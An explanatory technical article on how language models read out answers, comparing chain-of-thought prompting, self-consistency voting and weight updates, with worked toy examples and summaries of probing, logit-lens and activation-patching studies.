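# Chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency compared with weight updates for changing how a language model reads out its answers

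## What does it mean for a model to read out an answer?

A language model can output a wrong answer even when a simple classifier can recover the right one from the model's internal states, the numbers it computes while producing the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, although half the conclusions were invalid. A linear classifier using the model's internal states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with about 90 percent accuracy.

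Two popular remedies don't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Chain-of-thought prompting (CoT) has the model write out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers. Self-consistency samples several traces for the same question and keeps the most common final answer. The alternative is to change the weights. Which of these can help depends on where the answer gets lost between the model's internal states and its output.

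### From text to token

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The Qwen3 models have a vocabulary of 151,669 entries (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The model turns each token into a vector, typically about a thousand numbers long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen3-0.6B. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as two additions, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block.

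The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, so it falls to attention to move information between positions. At the current position the model computes a query vector $q$, and every position up to and including that one has a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The weight on position $t$, in the notation of Phuong and Hutter's *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})},$$

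where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The block sums the values with these weights and adds the result, after a linear map, to the current state. A position can draw on earlier positions and never on later ones. So when a prompt ends with a request for YES or NO, whatever the answer depends on must have reached the last position by this route, in one hop or several. Newer models economise here: *ArchSpace* (2026) lists Qwen3.5 with full attention in only one layer of four, and a cheaper mechanism, Gated DeltaNet, in the other three. Earlier text still reaches later positions in such a model, only by a more mixed route.

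What happens at the end of the stack is short enough to write in one line. Let $h$ be the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, $N$ the final normalisation, which rescales that vector, and $W$ the output head, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Then

$$z = W \cdot N(h), \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Each entry $z_v$ is a logit, or score, for token $v$. It is the dot product of the normalised state with that token's row of the output head. The second formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. A decoding program then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to $p$, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the result. In Qwen3-0.6B, the output head is the same matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, so retraining one retrains the other. Qwen3-8B uses two separate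 matrices.

For a YES-or-NO question most of the vocabulary drops out of the picture, and what counts is the margin, the difference between two logits:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}} = (w_{\text{YES}} - w_{\text{NO}}) \cdot N(h).$$

For a yes/no question, the model answers YES when the margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, is above zero, and NO when it is below. For questions with many possible answers, Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, use the logit of the correct first token minus the logit of its strongest competitor. A margin measures a one-word answer well but only partly measures a longer one. When they edited the final state of models that had got a factual question wrong, the correct first token then won in the majority of failures in most of the models, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

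### Looking at a state before the output

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. To probe for validity, for example, they collect states from valid and invalid arguments, fit the classifier on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the states correlate with the label, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that it does not show that the model uses that information. The probe may also have found something other than the intended property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100 percent accuracy, but the separation came entirely from differences in task formatting.

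The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own normalisation and output head to a state $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer, $z_\ell = W \cdot N(h_\ell)$, as though the remaining layers added nothing. At the top layer this gives the model's true logits, as *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) points out. In the middle layers of the models in that study, the top token was often an ordinary word instead of an answer letter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found a worse problem in some older models, with the lens often returning the input token itself in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M. The paper's correction, the tuned lens, learns one affine map per layer to convert the state into the form the output head takes as input. It fits these maps to the model's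 own final predictions, without using correct answers.

A probe learns its own direction in the state from labelled data, while the logit lens has to use the directions in $W$, so the two can give very different results. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) tested eight models on questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the state at the last prompt token recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of at least 0.969 in every model, while the logit lens on the intermediate state scored between 0.500 and 0.583. Later layers could still have translated the information into a form the output head can use, but the models' actual Yes/No answers scored only 0.350 to 0.525, which shows that these layers mostly didn't. A control probe on shuffled labels did far worse, so the real probe probably hadn't just memorised its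 training items.

### Narrow and broad

People use "read-out" for two different things, and a good deal of disagreement about prompts comes from mixing them up.

In the narrow sense, the read-out is the fixed map from the last hidden state to the token scores, which consists only of $N$ and $W$. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for $W$, the output head, and gives an example that isolates its effect. The example uses Pythia-1B, an open model with public training checkpoints, at step 1,000, less than one percent of the way through its pretraining. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", this checkpoint produces a hidden state that favours "is" under its own output head but "are" under the finished model's. The paper calls information available when a probe can decode it from the state, and natively expressed when the model's own output head prefers the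 correct answer. Here the fault lay in $W$, and more training corrected it. Most of the paper's evidence concerns this early stretch of pretraining, so it shows that an output head can be faulty but not that this is common in finished models.

No prompt can change the read-out in the narrow sense. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the training procedure updates the weights by repeating the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is all the weights, including $W$, and $\eta$ is the step size. The prompting procedure keeps the trained weights fixed and only adds to the text. Phuong and Hutter correctly classify chain of thought and majority voting as inference. Voting affects the network even less than a prompt does, because the votes are counted outside it after each run has finished.

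In the formula $z = W \cdot N(h)$, $z$ depends on $h$ as well as $W$, and a prompt strongly influences $h$.

We therefore use "read-out" in a broad sense, to mean the whole path from the place where a probe can decode the answer to the output token, including later layers and attention. Laubrock (2026) uses a similar idea in *Represented but misread*, borrowing a scheme from the psychology of judgment to split the model's work into two lenses in series. The first encodes the cues of a text in an internal representation, and the second turns this representation into an answer. Late layers are part of the path because each contributes to the final scores. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) measures these contributions block by block, recording how much each attention and feed-forward output changes the logit of the emitted token.

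Whether a prompt can repair the read-out in this broad sense is an empirical question, and there is good evidence that prompts can at least affect it. Ruscio and Thompson searched for facts that a model got right under one prompt format and wrong under another, with the question itself unchanged. When they copied late internal states from the successful run into the failing one, support for the correct answer transferred too. The weights were identical throughout. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports a similar result for CoT. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, hidden states for arguments the model judges valid and those it judges invalid form tighter and better separated clusters when the model reasons first. This directly shows only that the model's state is more decisive, but accuracy also rose with CoT. How much of a weight update a prompt could imitate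 in principle is a separate, theoretical question.

Weight updates can also change a model's answers without changing $W$. Fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on examples of the desired behaviour, can adjust every matrix. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less computation. It freezes the existing matrices and learns, for a chosen few, a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 takes 16,000 new numbers, where full training would adjust a million. If LoRA is applied only to the attention layers, the output head stays unchanged, but the answers can still change because the last hidden state is different, as it is under a prompt. Unlike the effect of a prompt, the fine-tuned behaviour carries over to every later prompt.

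CoT is no longer purely a matter of prompting. The Qwen team trained its models to reason in writing, first by fine-tuning them on long reasoning traces and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Switching on Qwen3's "thinking mode" changes no weights, but it relies on the weight updates from that training.

### A model with two numbers

A toy example shows why the location of the fault matters. Take a hidden state with only two coordinates, (verdict, habit). The verdict is 1 for a valid conclusion and −1 for an invalid one. The habit coordinate is a general lean toward YES, and it equals 2 either way. The state is therefore (1, 2) for valid and (−1, 2) for invalid, and a probe needs only the sign of the first coordinate to be right every time. (Both vectors have the same length, so a plain rescaling would affect both margins alike, and the example leaves $N$ out.)

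Suppose that the YES row of $W$ minus the NO row is (0.1, 1). The margins are

$$0.1 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 2.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = 1.9.$$

Both margins are positive, so the model always answers YES. But valid conclusions still score higher than invalid ones, so anyone who can see the logits can correct the answers by moving the cut-off from 0 to 2.0. A prompt that lowered the habit coordinate by 2 on every question would correct them without moving the cut-off, because the margins would become 0.1 and −0.1. Voting over direct answers (answers without a trace) would not correct them. If YES and NO are the only options, the softmax gives YES a probability of 89 percent for a valid conclusion and 87 percent for an invalid one, so the majority is YES in both cases.

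Now let the direction be (0, 1). Both margins are exactly 2, so no cut-off can separate them, although the probe still works perfectly. One fix is to change the direction, which takes training. At (1, 0), for instance, the margins become 1 and −1. The other is to change the state while leaving every weight the same. Suppose the model first writes a trace that ends with its verdict in words. Attention at the answer position can now draw on those words, and the habit coordinate moves to 3 after "the conclusion follows" and to −3 after "the conclusion does not follow". The states are then (1, 3) and (−1, −3), and the old direction (0, 1) gives margins of 3 and −3.

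The trace also has to come out through $W$. If every row of $W$ ignored the verdict coordinate, and no later step carried the verdict over to the other coordinate, no trace could express it. But (0, 1) is the difference between just two rows, and the rows for words like "contradicts" or "however" may well give the verdict some weight. A trace can also work out the verdict step by step in text, without relying on one that was already there. Only experiments can show whether a real model does either of these.

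Real states also scatter, which makes the two faults harder to tell apart. With the earlier direction (0.1, 1), if the habit coordinate is 1.8 for a valid conclusion and 2.2 for an invalid one, the margins are 1.9 and 2.1, so the invalid conclusion has the larger margin. No cut-off sorts this pair correctly, though the probe still does. A direction that gives the verdict too little weight can therefore look like a pure threshold problem when the data has little scatter, even though moving the threshold may not fix it when there is more.

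### Why it bears on honesty

Laubrock sees a central problem for judging the honesty of language models when a model's answers no longer reflect what it represents internally. Villuri and colleagues give a reason to expect this: training on human preferences rewards answers that people accept and does not directly supervise the model's internal states.

Still, a mismatch between state and answer does not by itself make the answer a lie. One toy model selects YES because its cut-off is badly placed, and the other because its output head does not use the relevant coordinate; neither selects YES because YES is false. A user or auditor who sees only the answers can't tell these two models apart, or distinguish them from a model that never computed a verdict. Relying only on a probe risks crediting a model with knowledge that no part of it uses.

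## What does chain-of-thought change, and what does it leave fixed?

A model that writes a trace runs the same network again and again, on a text that grows by one token each time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a recursion. If $f$ is the function that maps a text to its next token, and $x$ is the prompt, then

$$f^{0}(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^{k}(x) \cdot f(f^{k}(x)),$$

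where the dot joins a token onto the end of a text. The function $f$, output head included, is the same at every step, and only the text changes. When the model gets to its answer, $h$ belongs to the last position of a longer text, and attention can have drawn on the whole trace to form it.

Information moves only upward through the layers. Layer 10 at a later position can use what layer 9 produced at earlier positions, but nothing from layer 25. A result that first appears near the top of the stack can therefore reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token, which re-enters at the bottom as input for the whole stack to process. So every intermediate result that returns to the early layers has already passed through the output head, which is why the toy model's trace needed other rows of $W$ to get around its bad YES/NO direction.

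Writing a reasoning trace can help the final answer by adding serial computation, storing intermediate results outside the hidden states, and putting the answer itself into the text, where the last step can copy it. A normal trace does all three at once, so finding out which one matters takes specially designed experiments.

### More steps than layers

Suppose a model has to track a ball that starts under cup 2 of five, given a list of swaps: 2 with 5, 1 with 4, 5 with 3, 3 with 1. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap produces "5, 5, 3, 1", and it can work out each of those tokens from only the previous position and the next swap. A model that has to answer at once must follow the entire list within a fixed number of layers, however long the list is.

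The cup game is a finite automaton, which reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Merrill and Sabharwal build on proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, roughly those that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Simulating automata in general is outside that class, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same. A suitable transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it can write a number of tokens proportional to the input length before answering. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A logarithmic number adds very little, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that it helps solve.

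*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar result for models that compute with very few bits of precision. Without a trace, such models can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰. With $T$ written steps, they can solve anything that a Boolean circuit with $T$ gates can. The paper's experiments fit the theory, with CoT greatly improving accuracy on composing permutations (the general form of the cup game), repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in shallow models. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on its trace can simulate any Turing machine.

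These theorems show only that suitable weights exist. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) points out that this doesn't establish whether the traces of real models use the extra capacity. The constructions also rely on idealised attention and a modified normalisation. The limits concern how a problem grows. They rule out a single fixed model that handles every length, but 28 layers may well be enough for a list of a dozen swaps, because a model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on.

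Still, trained models do run into something like this limit. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off on two tasks of this kind. In Parity, the model judges whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times, and in Cycle, whether a list of links connects two points. The models' answers were close to random guessing on both. The researchers also trained a Qwen2.5-7B model to reason about these tasks and tried to predict its final answer from its hidden states at each point in the trace. For Parity, the accuracy of these predictions stayed around 50 percent until the model counted the last digit, then rose above 90 percent.

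The most natural reading is that, on tasks like these, the model computes the answer by writing the trace, and the hidden state contained no answer beforehand that a better output head could have read out. So a jump in accuracy from CoT alone doesn't show that CoT repaired a faulty read-out, because accuracy would also jump if the model had never computed the answer without CoT.

### Old notes and fresh reasoning

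The cup game also shows the storage effect. Once the model has written "3", it no longer has to keep the ball's position in a hidden state. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason, describes attention heads that use earlier text to keep track in this way. When the model writes "Step 5", such a head attends to the model's own earlier "Step 4".

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates how much of the benefit of chain-of-thought comes from storage and how much from fresh computation. It tests an agent, a model that issues commands over several turns, in a tiny file system where each file is locked or unlocked. The agent has to archive every unlocked log file and must never touch a locked one. A background job occasionally flips a lock and announces which file it changed, but not the new value, so the agent has to work out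 the current state from the history, which always stays in the prompt. The researchers varied whether the model reasoned before each command and whether its reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the prompt.

When Qwen3-8B gave commands directly, 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 percent when it reasoned first. Generating the reasoning lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points even when all earlier reasoning traces were deleted. Keeping those traces lowered it by another 0.5 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar but smaller drop, from 15.2 percent with direct commands to between 3.4 and 4.8 percent with reasoning.

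Old notes did help when the agent didn't reason just before acting. They also helped in episodes twice as long, where keeping full traces cut the violation rate of a reasoning Qwen3-8B from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. But notes become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi collected 75 situations in which a note correctly listed a file as unlocked and a new event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of them when it had its notes, compared with 10 when it didn't.

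Replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots did not reproduce the benefit, so its content mattered too. Pan and colleagues report other experiments in which dots, or a special pause token, did help models solve problems. The model's architecture suggests why the results can differ. Each dot adds width to the computation by giving the model another position to compute at, but it adds no serial depth because it is always the same token and so carries no result back to the lower layers.

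More surprisingly, an accurate table of every file's lock, placed right before the command, did not reproduce the benefit either. The answer was in the prompt in plain text, but the model still used it poorly when it issued commands directly. This looks like a read-out failure in the broad sense, and it means storage alone isn't enough. The title's contrast needs qualifying, because "memory" in this experiment means text from earlier turns. Within a single turn, each new sentence of reasoning still draws on the sentences before it.

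### Copying the last number

A model has usually written the answer by the time it finishes a chain-of-thought trace. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) examines what the final step then does, using three small models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B) and 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K. Liu edited traces that had led to correct answers, fed them back as though the model had just written them, and had the model fill in the final answer.

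When every number in the trace was corrupted, the models got 8, 12 and 4 percent right. When every number except the correct result was corrupted, Qwen got 100 percent, Llama 99 and Gemma 58. Gemma did poorly in this set-up even with the untouched trace, reaching only 60 percent. So for the final step, it hardly mattered whether the working made sense, as long as the trace contained the correct result.

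In another test, Liu shuffled the steps of the trace but kept the correct answer at the end, and Qwen and Llama still answered almost perfectly. When Liu then added a wrong number after that answer, Qwen and Llama output the wrong number in 87 to 95 percent of cases. Gemma did so in 12 to 19 percent, measured only on problems where it could reliably reproduce its own answers. Qwen copied the number 89 percent of the time after "the answer is" but only 21 percent of the time after "Note:", so its copying depended heavily on the wording around the number, not just on its position at the end.

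Copying can also keep the model from doing arithmetic that it is able to do. When the trace had correct steps but a wrong final number, Qwen answered correctly 8 percent of the time. When Liu cut the trace off just before the result first appeared, leaving no final number to copy, Qwen answered correctly 40 percent of the time, mostly by doing the one remaining calculation.

Garcia ran a similar test on larger models, crossing good and bad working with good and bad answer lines. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K problems:

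| Trace given to the model | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps, correct answer line | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong steps, correct answer line | 95 | 99 |
| Correct steps, wrong answer line | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong steps, wrong answer line | 2 | 5 |

The line that states the answer affects the model's final answer far more than the steps do, although correct steps give some protection against a wrong line. This complicates a popular test of whether a trace is genuine, which is to corrupt parts of the trace and see which ones the final answer depends on. In Garcia's tests, corrupting the last third of a trace lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score by 76 percentage points. After Garcia removed the sentence that states the answer, the same corruption lowered the score by 4 points, so most of the apparent importance of the last steps came from that sentence.

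Larger models copied wrong answers less often in these tests. In Liu's test, the rate of copying an added wrong number fell to about 10 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and to between 5 and 32 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. In Garcia's version, which replaces the stated answer instead of adding a second one, models of around 7 billion parameters still nearly always ended up wrong, while Phi-4, with 14 billion, followed the wrong line 30 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-32B only 1 percent. Some of that decline may come from the test, because Garcia gave the two largest models a different version of the conflicting traces, and the 32B model could solve 30 percent of the problems from the question alone. Copying is also especially easy in arithmetic. Shuffling the steps of a trace does modest damage on GSM8K but did far more on a logical deduction task where the answer is a letter.

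The basic division of labour between the trace and the final answer probably does carry over. In ordinary generation, with no edited traces, the final answers of Liu's three models matched the last number in the trace 96 to 97 percent of the time, and even wrong answers matched it at least 90 percent of the time. This isn't a fault in itself, since a model that has correctly worked out 18 and written "18" ought to answer 18, but it changes where mistakes come from. A direct answer depends on the later layers and the output head extracting the answer from an abstract state, whereas after a trace the last step only has to repeat a recent token, which even models with a billion parameters do well. The hard part of the read-out now happens in the steps, so if they end on a wrong number, the answer will usually be wrong too.

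### What the trace's hidden states contain

A trace has hidden states at every position, and these might contain more information than its text. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* using activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run into another. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve GSM8K problems with a trace and saved the hidden states. Then they asked for a direct answer to the same question, replaced the state at the last prompt position with one saved state from the same layer, and let the model continue generating.

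Llama got 8.7 percent of the problems right with direct answers and 84.6 percent with CoT. For 99.5 percent of the problems, at least one patch made the direct run produce the right answer, including nearly all of those where the original trace had gone wrong. The figure for Qwen was 99.7 percent.

This doesn't prove that the answer was there all along, because only one of many patches had to work for a problem to count. A typical Llama trace on GSM8K has around 180 tokens, and the researchers patched half of the 32 layers, so each problem got close to 3,000 attempts, and they used the answer key to identify the successful ones. Single patches worked much less often, between about 20 and 31 percent of the time depending on layer depth. When the researchers replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 percent of those patches still led to the right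 answer.

Many of the patched runs started to write out their working despite an instruction not to. Llama was right in 62.5 percent of the runs that wrote full reasoning, but in only 10.8 percent of those that gave just an answer. States from the beginning of a trace also worked better than states from the end, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they delivered a finished result. Much of the effect seems to come from patches that start the model reasoning again, though I wouldn't say "probably most" without a further control.

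Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the method to 25 tasks. For each question, they grouped the trace's hidden states by whether patching each one in gave the right answer, then built a direction from the two groups' averages. Rotating a single late hidden state of the direct run towards that direction raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46 to 85 percent, compared with 69 percent for CoT. The model wrote about 19 tokens instead of 197. Qwen's accuracy rose from 52 to 86 percent.

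The weights were the same throughout, so the last few layers and the output head can evidently produce the right answer when they get a suitable state. This counts against the idea that the end of the network is broken for these questions. But nobody can find that state without the answer key. On a true-or-false question, a state that "recovers" the answer may just make the model output "True" when the key has "True". Averaging the directions over all the questions in a task eliminated the gain, and so did training a regression to predict the direction from the direct prompt. So the experiment only gives an upper limit on what changing the state could do.

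### Is the answer there before the first word?

If the model's answer is already determined before it starts to write, the trace can do little more than express or justify it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found signs of this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last token before the trace to predict which of two answers the model would give. The probes' AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.98 in every model for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and 0.81 to 0.96 for judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, the task where CoT improved accuracy most.

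The researchers then added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote, which often flipped the answer. The traces changed to match, and one model justified its new answer by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player. Because the researchers kept adding the direction throughout the trace, the flips show that it influences the answer during writing, but not that the answer was final beforehand. Changing the text could also change the answer. When the researchers substituted a misleading trace on the anachronism task, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

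Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, came to the opposite conclusion with small algebra puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Across nine models, probes on the hidden states before the trace recovered the value of A with 18 to 26 percent accuracy. During the trace, accuracy rose to between 93 and 100 percent, typically a few tokens before the model wrote the value. The final answer changed when the researchers swapped in hidden states from another problem during the trace, but not during the question.

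Both sides rely on probes, but Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that probes can settle little here. Changing one digit in a question clearly changed the hidden state at the last prompt token, yet a standard probe could identify the digit there only 12 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. So a value may be present even when a probe fails to find it, and a successful probe may be picking up the inputs rather than a value the model computed. Merin therefore retested the claim of Kudo and colleagues by swapping whole states between matched problems. When the model answered directly, swapping the states at the tokens between the sub-problem and the answer almost never carried the sub-answer over (0.2 to 0.3 percent of pairs). This agrees with Kudo and colleagues for direct answers, apart from a possible weak early signal of the answer itself. Merin's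 results were inconclusive for runs with a reasoning trace.

Most of the disagreement seems to come from the choice of tasks. Xu and colleagues tested 12 tasks and found early hints of the final answer on questions of knowledge and common sense, but almost none on Parity and Cycle. On nearly every task, the answer they decoded at the start of the trace was less accurate than the model's direct answer. On the syllogisms and fictional worlds, by contrast, probes were much more accurate than the model's answers.

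An accurate early probe would not by itself show that the model had decided on an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes a signal of the final answer from a signal of whatever token the model is about to write. The probes of Cox and colleagues predict the answer the model will give, whether right or wrong. They can show that a trace follows an early commitment, but they cannot detect a correct answer that the model holds and fails to output.

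### Where a trace pays off

The standard reference on when CoT helps is a 2025 meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks by Zayne Sprague and colleagues. As Pan and colleagues summarise it, the gains were large on mathematics and symbolic logic, and far smaller or even negative elsewhere. The more recent results of Mehrafarin and Konstas show much the same profile. Here are some of their tasks, with accuracy in percent for direct answers and then for CoT:

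| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 9 → 85 | 20 → 90 |
| Tracking seven swapped objects | 16 → 45 | 13 → 74 |
| Working out who is lying (Web of Lies) | 51 → 92 | 58 → 95 |
| Everyday knowledge in several steps (StrategyQA) | 64 → 75 | 69 → 74 |
| Judging causes (Causal Judgement) | 53 → 59 | 56 → 55 |
| Picking a humorous misspelling (Ruin Names) | 71 → 62 | 54 → 51 |
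| Recommending a similar film | 63 → 53 | 66 → 60 |

Tracking swapped objects, the same task as the cup game, improves a lot with chain-of-thought, as the theory suggests it should. The tasks that get worse are ones where no step builds on the one before. Mehrafarin and Konstas suspect that the extra text leads the model away from a good first choice, much as deliberation can make people worse at recognition. Pan and colleagues mention a study that also found losses on psychological tasks where thinking longer makes people do worse.

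A table like this doesn't show whether chain-of-thought repaired the read-out or computed a new answer. Llama's 51 percent on Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task, is about what guessing would give. When answering directly, the model may never work out who is lying, or it may work this out without the result reaching the output. The biggest gains are on problems with many dependent steps, which suggests that they come mainly from computation, but on some tasks the trace may mostly help the model output an answer it has already computed.

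These comparisons also come from models that answer directly when told to. Current reasoning models such as Qwen3 are trained to write traces unprompted, so adding "think step by step" changes less. Xu and colleagues measured more than 10,000 characters per answer for Qwen3 and a little over 1,000 for the model they had trained on their own tasks, yet their model did best on Parity, Cycle and a third task of the same kind. To see what the trace contributes in a reasoning model, researchers now turn the reasoning off, as both Xu and colleagues and Mouseli and Moayedi did with Qwen3.

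## What can voting over sampled answers correct?

A single trace can go wrong by chance, so a model that reasons correctly in one run may slip in the next. Self-consistency pools many such runs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Prompt the model to write a trace before it answers.
2. Sample $m$ traces at a temperature above zero. (The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher one gives unlikely tokens a better chance.)
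3. Extract the final answer $a_i$ from each trace and return the most frequent one,

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a).$$

Self-consistency counts the votes for each answer. It works only when a program can match the answers, such as numbers or option letters.

In 2022, voting over 40 samples per question raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Voting barely helped a weaker model, UL2-20B, on two other tasks in the same paper. Its accuracy at joining the last letters of four words stayed at 0 percent, and its accuracy at tracking a coin through four flips rose from 50.4 to 50.5 percent.

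### What the vote estimates

Each sampled answer is a draw from the model's answer distribution. The probability of an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ adds up the contributions of every trace $r$ that could lead there:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid r, x).$$

Suppose the most probable trace has a probability of 20 percent and ends in 14, while four other traces, at 15 percent each, all end in 18. A decoder that followed only the most probable trace would output 14, but a vote over sampled traces favours 18, because the traces ending in 18 have a combined probability of 60 percent.

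Voting loses this advantage when the model answers without a reasoning trace. If the answer is a single token, greedy decoding already outputs the most probable one, and a vote over many samples converges to the same token. Changing the temperature doesn't help, because it changes the gaps between the probabilities but not their order.

Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as the number of samples grows, the vote converges to the mode of $p(a \mid x)$, the most probable answer, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy on a benchmark therefore converges to the share of questions whose mode is correct.

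With two possible answers and independent samples, five votes give the right answer if at least three of them are right. If a single sample is right with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}.$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 68.3 percent, and for $p = 0.4$ it is 31.7 percent. With 101 votes the figures are about 98 and 2 percent.

When there are more possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. At 40 percent it beats six different errors at 10 percent each. But a correct answer at 35 percent loses to one recurring error at 45 percent. What matters is the lead $\gamma$ of the most probable answer over the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a bound: with $K$ independent samples and $|A|$ possible answers, the vote returns the mode with probability at least

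$$1 - (|A| - 1)\, e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

In the example with scattered errors, the correct answer leads by 0.3, and a vote over 100 samples is guaranteed to select it at least 93 percent of the time. In the other example, the wrong answer leads by 0.1. If two more answers share the remaining 20 percent, a vote over 1,000 samples is guaranteed to select the wrong answer at least 97.9 percent of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) aptly calls plurality voting a "mode amplifier".

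A biased read-out produces this kind of recurring error because the bias pushes every run in the same direction. When the toy model that leans toward YES judges an invalid conclusion, one direct answer is right 13 percent of the time, and a majority vote over five such answers is right less than 2 percent of the time. If the model writes traces and most of them reach the right verdict, voting can correct the occasional wrong one, but the traces have already got around the bias.

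### How often the most common answer is wrong

Bay and Yearick also analysed public logs in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct made 256 attempts at each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500). A single attempt was right about 27 percent of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 45 percent by about 64 samples and hardly any further after that, although 88 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 256. Only 20 percent of the problems had a correct answer in more than half of the attempts, so for most of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered across different wrong answers.

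The gap is smaller for newer reasoning models. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and took 16 samples for each. The vote was right in 78.4 percent of cases, and the samples included a correct answer in 87.7 percent. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples only 43 percent of the time, so no rule for choosing among the samples could have corrected most of the errors.

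They then tried to correct the vote with eight more traces from the same model, but this rarely changed the result, even when only five had to agree on another answer to override the vote. Having the model write eight programs worked better. Switching to a different answer when at least six programs returned it corrected 2.59 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Running a program uses computation outside the network, so its errors may differ from those of the traces.

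An average gain can conceal a lot of losses. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote of 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered the chance of a right answer | 56.6% | 65.7% |

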